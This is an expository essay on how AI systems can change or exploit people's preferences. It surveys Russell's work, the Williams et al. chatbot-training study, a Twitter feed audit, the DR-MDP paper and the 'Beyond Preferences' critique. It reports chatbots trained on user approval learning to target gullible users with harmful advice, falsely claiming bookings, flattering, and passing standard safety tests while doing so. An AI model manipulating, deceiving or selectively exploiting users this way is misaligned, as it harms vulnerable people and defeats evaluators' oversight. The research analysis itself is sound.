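- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails. She can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she does, she has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
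- **Politics.** The user's question reveals her opinion, and she likes agreement.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, the booking assistant said it had booked tickets when it hadn't, and the advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. In the politics setting, the model agreed with even the most extreme views. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

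Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. These users' background information implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

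So few are enough because a chatbot can learn to treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose 2 per cent of users are exploitable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve only of good advice. A chatbot that treats all users alike does best by giving good advice, which earns approval for 98 per cent of its answers. If it can tell the users apart, it can earn approval for all of them. The gain is only two percentage points, but the harmful answers don't lower the other users' ratings, because those users never see them. Russell proposed that AI systems keep a separate model of each person, and a chatbot trained on approval can use such models to find the people it can mislead. Training on paid raters' judgements is safer in this respect, since the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

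The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when it made up three-quarters of the total. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about tickets to discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

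Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original model on standard published tests of flattery and toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. Safety training improved some models' scores on these tests, but those models continued to harm therapy users.

Asking the chatbot to reason before it answered did not help either. A version trained on users of whom 10 per cent were exploitable almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers.

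These results are stronger evidence than the recommender simulations that a system will learn to exploit people, because the researchers used a real language model with safety training and a plausible source of feedback. But much of what the model learned did not involve changing preferences. In the therapy and politics settings, it told people what they already wanted to hear. Each conversation there consisted of a single answer and a rating, so the model could gain nothing from what the user might want later. The booking assistant mostly benefited from users' false beliefs. Only the advice setting comes close to Russell's claim, because there the chatbot moved an undecided person towards an action and then benefited from the person's later ratings. The researchers describe that setting as unrealistic, since the harmful action always turned out to be pleasant.

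They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where changing a person should bring more reward. The training was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, but the experiment does not show this.

The researchers say they did not involve real users because repeatedly releasing such models would be costly and raise ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study also concerns what people believe rather than what they want.

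### What happens to real users

Simulated users change in the ways their designers chose, so only studies of real people can show whether feeds have shifted anyone's preferences. Milli, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, such as by replying, sharing or lingering.

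The researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of users' decisions about whom to follow.

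The algorithm's choices were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers typically vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 and slightly better about their own side by 0.08.

The audit shows that a real feed can affect how people feel about others, at least immediately after they read a tweet. The researchers asked about single tweets and did not test whether the feeling lasted, so the result gives only limited support to the claim that feeds have changed what users want. It also does not show that the algorithm had learned to influence anyone, because angry posts attract replies and an algorithm designed only to maximize immediate replies would promote them too.

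Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. People did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen for them, although in Twitter's own experiments people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. This is a problem for reading preferences directly from behaviour, as engagement-based feeds do. It also fits poorly with Russell's account of the feeds, because if a system had changed people's preferences, they should say they like what it shows them. A simpler explanation may be that the feed exploits impulses people already have and would rather not act on. The finding does not rule out change, since a feed could strengthen an impulse without changing a person's considered opinion of it.

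The researchers then built an alternative feed from the tweets each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But relying on what people said they wanted may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

Evidence from YouTube is less favourable to Russell. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reach extreme channels through links on other sites and their own subscriptions. These viewers may already have been looking for such videos, rather than being led to them step by step by YouTube's recommendations, as many people had suspected. Large experiments with the recommendations have also found only limited short-term effects on people's opinions. These findings weaken the claim that feeds have already changed what users want, but they count more against quick changes than against a slow drift over years,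 which short experiments cannot detect.

In his 2019 book, Russell presented the resurgence of fascism as one consequence of manipulative influence on preferences. The 2022 paper by Carroll, Russell and colleagues was more cautious, saying that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

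## The 2024 paper that gave up fixed preferences

Designers need to know which changes in a person's preferences would count as harm, whatever feeds have done to their users so far. The answer depends on whether a change is judged by her old preferences or her new ones. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan, all CHAI researchers, took up this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the assistance game θ was fixed, but in their model it can change, including through the machine's actions.

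The paper begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this is the problem of Ulysses, who told his crew to ignore his orders to untie him. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she eats what she likes and ends up truly content, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

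### A θ that can move

A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a machine that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- S, a set of world states.
- Θ, the set of reward parameters θ that the person could come to have.
- A, the machine's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state and also of the next θ.
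- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

In this model, the machine is given the person's θ and how each action would affect it, which removes the uncertainty central to Russell's second principle. Carroll and colleagues think this simplification strengthens their argument, because if it is still unclear what a machine should do when it has complete information about what a person wants and would come to want, better learning can't settle the question.

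Each reward function scores every step, including steps when the person has a different θ. For example, sober Harriet and drunk Harriet each have a view about whether a taxi should take drunk Harriet to another bar.

A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where the same θ scores every step from first to last. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. Where such a policy exists, the machine can simply follow it. Otherwise somebody has to decide which preferences count.

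### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. By his original preferences, each showing is worth −100 and each step of being left alone is worth 10, even at times when he happens to be a believer. By a believer's preferences, a showing is worth 100 and being left alone −100. Over three steps, starting from his original outlook, the totals are:

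| Policy | By original preferences | By a believer's preferences | By his preferences at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The two Bobs disagree about the best policy, so the example is normatively ambiguous. The last column gives what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first showing scores −100, because Bob does not yet believe, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, a showing at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1) in total and leaving him alone earns 10H, so influencing him earns more whenever H is greater than 2.

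If becoming a believer is really so bad for Bob, his original self arguably should have scored it far below −100, and lower still over a longer period. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

A smaller example in the appendix makes it harder to defend real-time reward by accepting the result and saying that Bob is better off as a happy believer. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather the machine left her alone at every step. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The machine therefore influences her against the wishes of both selves, because the influenced self gives higher scores. That could be right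 only if the two selves' scores are on a common scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for Alice's and Bob's lollipops and pinpricks. Even then, Carroll and colleagues think the machine should respect what all her selves agree on.

Carroll and colleagues also retell Bob's story with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her be. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants to be nudged even when tired. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues grant that this might be paternalistic. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can do both. A fuller description would distinguish the two cases, for instance by recording that exercise is healthy. They accept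 this but doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a machine that meets thousands of such cases.

### Keeping Bob as he is

An obvious fix is to score every step by θ₀, the person's initial preferences. The machine then gets no direct reward for changing those preferences. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the machine leaves him alone, as he would want.

If Bob is already a believer when the machine arrives, however, it shows him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he happens to recover his original outlook, the machine converts him back, even though he no longer wants that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if the machine has kept him a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

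In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot cook soup together in a video game. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished plates, but he comes to like whatever he does. Putting one onion in a pot would move his preferences halfway from plates to onions. A robot that serves his initial preferences therefore has a reason to block his way to the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score.

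Russell's 2019 instruction to serve current preferences can be read in two ways in a DR-MDP. The machine could take current preferences to be θ₀, the preferences the person starts with, which leads to lock-in. Or it could take them to be θₜ, the preferences the person has at each moment, which is the real-time reward objective.

### The reluctant poet

Scoring by initial preferences can also drive a person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would score each step of that life at −10.

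If the assistant uses θ₀, it should push Derek into poetry and keep him there. His ambition disappears once he starts writing, but the assistant continues to serve it. Replacing −10 with any lower number would not change the recommendation, because the sum leaves out the unhappy poet's scores.

Optimizing real-time reward gives the more attractive result here because the AI leaves Derek alone, but the same objective leads it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer who considered only one of these men would choose an objective that gives a bad result for the other.

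### Eight notions of alignment

An objective for a DR-MDP is a function U(ξ) that scores a whole trajectory ξ, the record of every state, action and set of preferences θ. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score of step t under preferences θ, θ_H is the person's θ at the end, and "inaction" is the policy of always doing nothing. Sums run over all steps, and the machine maximises their expected value.

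| Notion | Formula | Intended merit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The self who lives through a moment judges it | Often pays the machine to change people, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier selves count for nothing, so the machine can shape its own judge |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Later preferences earn nothing, so there seems to be no reason to alter them | Lock-in, and possibly misery for later selves, as with Derek |
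| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · R(t; θ) | Preferences can develop as they would have without the machine | Gives up on improving that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Rules out influence entirely | Rules out good influence too, and may leave only inaction |
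| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the present step alone | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to change it | Some influence pays at once, and the machine is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*) for one chosen θ* | Serves the correct preferences, if someone can identify them | Someone must choose θ*, and serving it can still move a person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Find π with E[Σ R(t; θ)] at least as high as under inaction for every θ, such that no other such policy is as good for every θ and better for one | No self does worse than without the machine | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

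Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. It makes converting Bob worthwhile even if there is only one step, because Bob judges the conversion after he has become a believer. Derek's assistant would keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of everything that happened.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could reach. This extends Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge should be one people judge beneficial both before and after it. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is best, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the machine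 encourage either career. It never compares one self's scores with another's, so it doesn't need a common scale.

But ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that the machine could bring about. A machine that can change people in more ways has to satisfy more possible selves, including fanatical ones, so the rule tends to permit less as the machine becomes more persuasive. ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward are the only formulas in the table that leave both Bob and Derek alone without anybody picking a favoured θ, but they also leave Diana on the sofa.

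Carroll and colleagues offer these toy examples as proof that each of the eight notions fails in some case. The examples don't show how often the notions would fail in practice, and they don't rule out a ninth notion that does better. However, the cases of Bob and Diana suggest that such a notion would have to use more information than the numbers in a DR-MDP.

### How far ahead the machine looks

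Bob's conversion brings a benefit only from the third step, so a designer might hope to prevent it by making the machine plan fewer steps ahead. Earlier researchers had disagreed on whether shorter planning horizons help. Some recommended them, while others found that longer horizons removed certain kinds of influence.

To compare objectives, Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently than it would if the machine did nothing. This is broader than the usual idea of an influence incentive because it includes side effects. For example, a machine rewarded only for behaving randomly could have such an incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

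A short horizon prevents some influence. A machine that plans three steps ahead cannot learn a scheme that takes ten, and it has less time to make up any reward the scheme loses at first. The paper considers cases where there are two θs, there is no randomness and the person cannot change back. It proves that if the average reward per step after influence can exceed the best average without it, influence is optimal under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. Any initial loss is finite, so the higher average eventually makes up for it.

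Clickbait is the opposite case, because readers click on it now and trust the site less afterwards. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead always serves it, while one that optimizes further ahead accounts for the later loss and stops. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict its users.

Sometimes influencing a person is worthwhile only at medium horizons. In one example from the appendix, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing her gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step.

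| Steps | Influence | Leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A designer who tried horizons of 4 and 20 steps would find no influence at either, and might wrongly assume that every horizon in between was safe.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, each by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. But that prediction depended on which videos the system would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. This supports Russell's endnote about A/B tests.

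### What existing training methods resemble

Developers usually train a machine on one reward function with no θ in it. The training method then settles, without anyone having decided it, which self does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues match several methods to the eight notions:

- **Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks** resemble real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.
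- **Inverse reinforcement learning** resembles initial reward, provided that giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, since raters judge an answer after reading all of it and the wording may have swayed them. If a whole answer counts as one step, the method is closer to myopic reward.
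- **Methods that try to correct for people's biases** resemble privileged reward, with the unbiased preferences as θ*.

The match for inverse reinforcement learning is awkward for the Berkeley group because assistance games grew out of that technique. A machine that learns what Harriet wants this year and then serves those preferences for ten years ignores any later change in them. The machine in an assistance game keeps learning, but if Harriet changed her mind, it would have to treat her new behaviour as evidence about what she had wanted all along.

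Carroll and colleagues admit that these matches are loose. The matches assume, for example, that the machine can work out a person's θ from what it observes, and that people with the same θ change in the same ways. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the preferences of different people at different moments, in proportions nobody has chosen. Carroll and colleagues describe flattering chatbots and clickbait feeds as consistent with their analysis, though other explanations would also fit.

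### Who ranks the lives

A DR-MDP scores a life one step at a time, whereas Russell defined a preference as a ranking of whole future lives. His definition avoids some of these problems. If Derek could take the two-films test, he would see himself miserable at his desk and might rank that life below the one he has. Or he might still rank it first, because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Either way, he would have taken his later self's judgment into account.

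Bob could likewise rank a life in which good evidence changes his mind above one in which he never reconsiders anything, and both above a life in which a feed converts him. A machine that followed this ranking would have no reason to keep his opinions as they are. Lock-in comes from applying today's step-by-step scores to every later step, which a ranking of whole lives needn't do.

The formalism allows such a ranking, because U(ξ) scores a complete trajectory, including what the person wants at each point. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for any U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. Its state records the entire history, and it gives no reward until the end, when the reward is U(ξ). A fixed ranking in Russell's broad sense is therefore compatible with a changing θ.

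The theorem doesn't determine whose ranking to use. Suppose Harriet is choosing between medicine and a monastery. A life in medicine scores 7 on her present tastes and 5 on how content she expects to be, while a life in the monastery scores 4 and 9. She gives tastes and contentment equal weight, so the monastery wins by 6.5 to 6. Ten years later she thinks contentment is overrated and gives it only a quarter of the weight, so medicine wins by 6.5 to 5.25 on the same scores. Her earlier and later rankings of whole lives are each complete and consistent, but a machine cannot act on both.

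Parfit had already argued that nobody can assess a life from outside time, because every assessment comes from the person at a particular moment. Pettigrew's weighted average is one way to combine these assessments. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant advance, but they doubt that a person's weights are separate from her utilities. Bob's low opinion of life as a believer, for example, presumably already includes his view of how much the believer's happiness should count. They also warn that a person who reconsidered her weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans.

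A single reward function can also be kept by treating θ as part of the state of the world, like the count of roses already smelled. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues explain why this doesn't resolve Bob's case. Suppose the machine shows him a conspiracy theory while he is a believer, and the new function has to score that situation. If the score must be 100, because he likes it at the time, the function is just real-time reward written differently. If it needn't be 100, somebody still has to choose between the believer's 100 and the original Bob's −100. Bob's two selves judge the same event by different standards, whereas the person smelling roses had one standard throughout, which took account of how many she had smelled.

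The paper's examples don't prove that people's deepest preferences change. Bob may have had one true reward function all along, and his apparent change may be a measurement error. The paper allows for this because it defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her at the time. Hunger or a false belief could therefore look like a change in θ, although Russell would call correcting a false belief an update rather than a change. But to recover a true reward function, a machine would need either a correct model of every human bias or the judgment of a person in ideal conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't get such a model from behaviour alone, and Russell's two films would supply such a judgment if someone could make them. In practice, a designer would face conflicting reward functions even if a true one existed.

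Russell's own 2019 suggestion that machines learn people's meta-preferences appears only as a possible extension. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score what the machine does and cannot separately score how a person's θ changed. So Bob cannot tell the machine that he minds being converted by a feed but not by evidence, unless the difference shows up in the machine's actions or the state of the world.

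### Acceptable, if not optimal

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a difficult trade-off. Designers can build a machine that adds value only where all of a person's selves agree, and risk it doing almost nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk being wrong. There may be no definitively best choice. In the abstract on the conference's page, Carroll and colleagues are blunter, calling the current alignment paradigm "ill-posed" because it leaves these questions undetermined.

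They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and societies combine their members' preferences despite impossibility theorems about combining them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a system trained on feedback can try thousands of ways of changing someone's mind and keep whichever works best, which a person helping a friend usually can't do.

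Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (August 2024), which cites the DR-MDP paper. It accepts that a machine could help someone who is still discovering what she wants, as in the bandit model of Chan and colleagues, by aiming to satisfy the preferences she will discover. This leaves open how to assist a person whose preferences change even though she is well informed, whether through drift, choice or a transformative experience.

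Researchers have since faced the same question about moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier or later moral preference, and concludes that methods which learn only from choices are poor at working out how and why people changed. A person who answers a question differently on two occasions may have reconsidered or may be inconsistent, and a machine that sees only her answers has little basis for deciding which. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concedes that people's preferences constantly drift and that a model of them at best compresses many dimensions into a single score.

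Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating alignment as control over how AI systems influence preferences, rather than as satisfying them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. On this view, Alice may crave fast food and be resolved to eat well at the same time, so her assistant may be facing two layers of her preferences rather than an earlier and a later Alice.

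They also argue that asking people what they want helps create the answer, and that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral". This could undermine natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, which all depend on a comparison with inaction. Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged this difficulty. Their clickbait example treats serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

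Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The last condition would let Diana's trainer nudge her if she approved after thinking it over. That condition helps less with Bob, who might reflect carefully both before and after his conversion and endorse a different outlook each time.

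## Norms and agreements in place of preferences, 2024 onward

If Bob can sincerely endorse either outlook, asking him again won't settle what a machine should show him. A librarian would consider what librarians owe their readers, rather than try to work out which Bob was the real one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose that an AI system should likewise meet standards that suit its job, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

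Carroll, a CHAI researcher, had written the DR-MDP paper with Russell that May. The other three, Zhi-Xuan at MIT, Franklin at University College London and Ashton at the University of Cambridge, worked elsewhere but knew the Berkeley work well. Ashton and Franklin had quoted *Human Compatible* in their 2022 work on preference manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan had contributed to another May 2024 paper, on proving AI systems safe, with Russell as a core author. The four released their critique in August, and *Philosophical Studies* published the final version on 9 November.

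"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) grants that Russell had already listed the main difficulties in 2019, including preference change, antisocial preferences and the gap between what people want and what they do. It argues that nobody can properly address these difficulties while treating preferences as basic. It calls the view it opposes the preferentist approach and divides it into four theses. The approach is a cluster of views more than a single theory, but according to the paper, most work on alignment assumes at least two of the four.

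| Thesis | Main objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | Preferences come from values and reasons, which may have no common scale | Models of how people with limited time weigh their values |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI to that standard | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and the standard permits terrible preferences | Systems that rank options only within a task, and methods for reasoning about norms |
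| A system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences | They change, conflict and may be unacceptable | Standards for the system's role |
| A system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | Nobody could compute the total, and nobody able to build such a system has reason to | Standards that those affected agree on |

### Preferences made from values

Philosophers call preference a thin concept, because saying that Harriet prefers one letter to another means only that she ranks it higher. A thick concept, such as honesty, beauty or health, also describes the thing it evaluates. Someone who calls a letter honest praises it and implies that the writer believed what she wrote.

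The difference matters when a machine handles a new case. Suppose Harriet rejects a long, exaggerated reference letter in favour of a short, accurate one. Next time, her assistant can write a short letter that exaggerates or a long one that doesn't. Her earlier choice is consistent with either, so a machine that recorded only that choice can't predict which she would want. It also needs her reason, which was that the first letter was dishonest. A machine can't always detect such qualities the way it detects length. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with existing work across the whole field.

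Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then acts. Her preferences come from the second stage, which sometimes produces none. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not consider them equally good. Values that a person cannot put on one scale are called incommensurable, and they leave gaps in her ranking of the options.

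The paper also answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it. A machine could assume that people make good use of limited time and thinking power, an idea known as resource rationality. A habit then counts as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a snap decision. This assumption would rule out the Harriet who takes tea because she hates it, but it is one of the "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need.

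Some of the first critique applies more to reward functions than to Russell's view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise. Russell had conceded in 2019 that rationality doesn't require such sums, and a ranking of whole lives can put a life of kept promises first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite him among those who make self-regarding preferences the target of alignment, although his ranking covers what happens to other people. The incommensurability objection does apply to his view, because his two-films test assumes a complete ranking.

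### Trading without a complete ranking

Decision theorists have a standard argument that such gaps are dangerous. Suppose Alice can't rank a nun's life against a surgeon's, even when the surgeon gets an extra week's holiday, but she prefers the surgeon's life with the holiday to the same life without it. A broker can arrange any of these lives for her and knows that she will accept a swap whenever the new life isn't worse than the one she has.

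| | Alice without a rule | Alice with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Surgeon with holiday | Surgeon with holiday |
| Broker offers the nun's life | Accepts | Accepts |
| Broker offers the surgeon's life without the holiday | Accepts | Refuses |
| Ends with | Surgeon without holiday | Nun |

In the first column, each swap looks acceptable, yet Alice ends up with a life she considers worse than the one she started with. The broker has taken a week's holiday from her, given her nothing in return, and could do it again. Philosophers have used this kind of example, called a money pump, to argue that a rational agent must have complete preferences.

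In the second column, Alice follows an extra rule never to accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the surgeon's life with the holiday at the first swap, so she refuses the surgeon's life without it at the second. She keeps the nun's life, which is no worse than what she began with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this reply to Elliott Thornley and a formal treatment of it to Sami Petersen, and conclude that a rational agent need not maximise any utility function.

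The rule protects Alice from the broker, but she may still have a reason to fill the gap in her ranking. Suppose that tomorrow she must choose between the nun's life and the surgeon's, and that the surgeon's life is equally likely to come with or without the holiday. If she tosses a coin in both cases, she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a nun and a 25 per cent chance of each version of the surgeon's life. If she plans today to become a surgeon only with the holiday, she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a nun and a 50 per cent chance of becoming a surgeon with the holiday. The plan is better by her own preferences, but it makes her behave exactly like someone who ranks the nun's life between the two versions of the surgeon's. A machine that plans ahead might complete its preferences in the same way, whatever its designers intended.

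Two other arguments in the paper don't depend on money pumps. For a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute the choices the theory requires, so even a powerful machine would have to approximate them. The theory also predicts little by itself, since even a system that never does anything counts as maximising some utility function.

Designers might want a machine that leaves some outcomes unranked. Suppose Harriet's writing assistant earns an average of 9 points when she asks for proofreading and 5 when she asks it to find holes in her argument. Over ten tasks, five of each kind, it earns 70 points. If it can convince her that her arguments are already sound, so that she asks only for proofreading, it earns 90. This influence incentive arises because the assistant compares totals across tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that can compare two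 histories only if the user asked for the same tasks at the same times in both. It would still try to do each task well, but it would have no preference about which tasks the user chose.

They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale. They also say that a utility-maximising machine might avoid the same dangers by remaining uncertain about what to maximise, and cite the CIRL and off-switch papers. This is a substantial concession to Russell because, if it is right, their second critique shows that designers have alternatives to his approach, but not that his approach is unsafe.

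### What a writing assistant owes its user

Expected utility theory accepts any consistent ranking, including a sadist's, so something else has to determine which preferences a machine should act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned preferences for narrow tasks. People buying groceries can weigh quality against price fairly easily, and a system limited to that task does limited damage if it misjudges the tradeoff. For an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years, they propose alignment with the ideal of a good assistant instead.

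Suppose Harriet is writing a memoir. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what she wants from it. The paper cites the original assistance game for this requirement. If she can't decide whether to publish a chapter that would hurt her sister, the assistant explains the likely consequences of each choice and leaves the decision to her. It gives more weight to her lasting values than to a passing request, while allowing those values to change. It also considers other people, so it might try to talk her out of a letter written in anger, and might refuse to help her harm someone.

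The assistant still has to learn her tastes to edit her prose, but they determine only what helping her involves. The standards determine how an assistant should treat her. In an assistance game, by contrast, everything the machine does follows from her reward function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI companies already train chatbots on standards but describe them as preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally like it. A rater who enjoys flattery can still mark a flattering answer as unhelpful, and that judgment is evidence about a standard. User ratings are different, because a thumbs up records that someone liked an answer. Training on simulated ratings of that kind produced the manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues studied.

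Roles also supply some of the information missing from the DR-MDP examples, where Bob's feed and Diana's fitness trainer had identical numbers. People hire trainers to push them, but they don't ask a news feed to change their views, so a standard for each role could treat the two cases differently. This would help less with a general assistant, whose role covers both news and exercise. The ideal permits "normatively acceptable" changes in a person's values and forbids manipulation, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't say how to tell them apart. They refer to the DR-MDP paper, which found no obvious way to do so.

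### Agreement in place of a total

People other than the assistant's users also have an interest in how it behaves. In another of the paper's examples, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the company only wants to know how much enjoyment the feature would bring, it can count the answers equally. But it has learned much less about whether to offer the feature, because it only asked users what they would enjoy and didn't ask anyone about the writers' claims to their work.

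Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and offer two justifications. One is based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject. The other is that everyone would prefer the veto on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Russell could accept the second justification without changing his view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it. For example, if most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a model trained on the majority vote will learn to repeat it.

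Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to a single machine that works out what all of humanity wants and maximises the total. They apply to AI the argument economists made against central planning, that no planner could gather and process that much information. They add that no company or government able to build such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial, and that whoever controlled it would have immense power. Russell's household robots, each with some extra loyalty to its owner, are already very different from such a machine. The objection applies more to the example he gave Gardels, of adding up everyone's utilities.

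The paper proposes many systems, each with standards negotiated by the people it affects, instead of a total of everyone's preferences. For a writing assistant, those people might be users, published authors, readers and teachers. A hypothetical agreement could let the assistant imitate a general style but forbid it to reproduce a protected story or make up a source. Users would give up free copies of protected stories, and authors would tolerate imitators. Neither group would get the arrangement it most wanted, but they could accept this one for different reasons, as Gabriel hoped people would when settling on fair principles. The machine would need to learn a limited list of constraints, which outsiders could argue about, rather than everybody's preferences.

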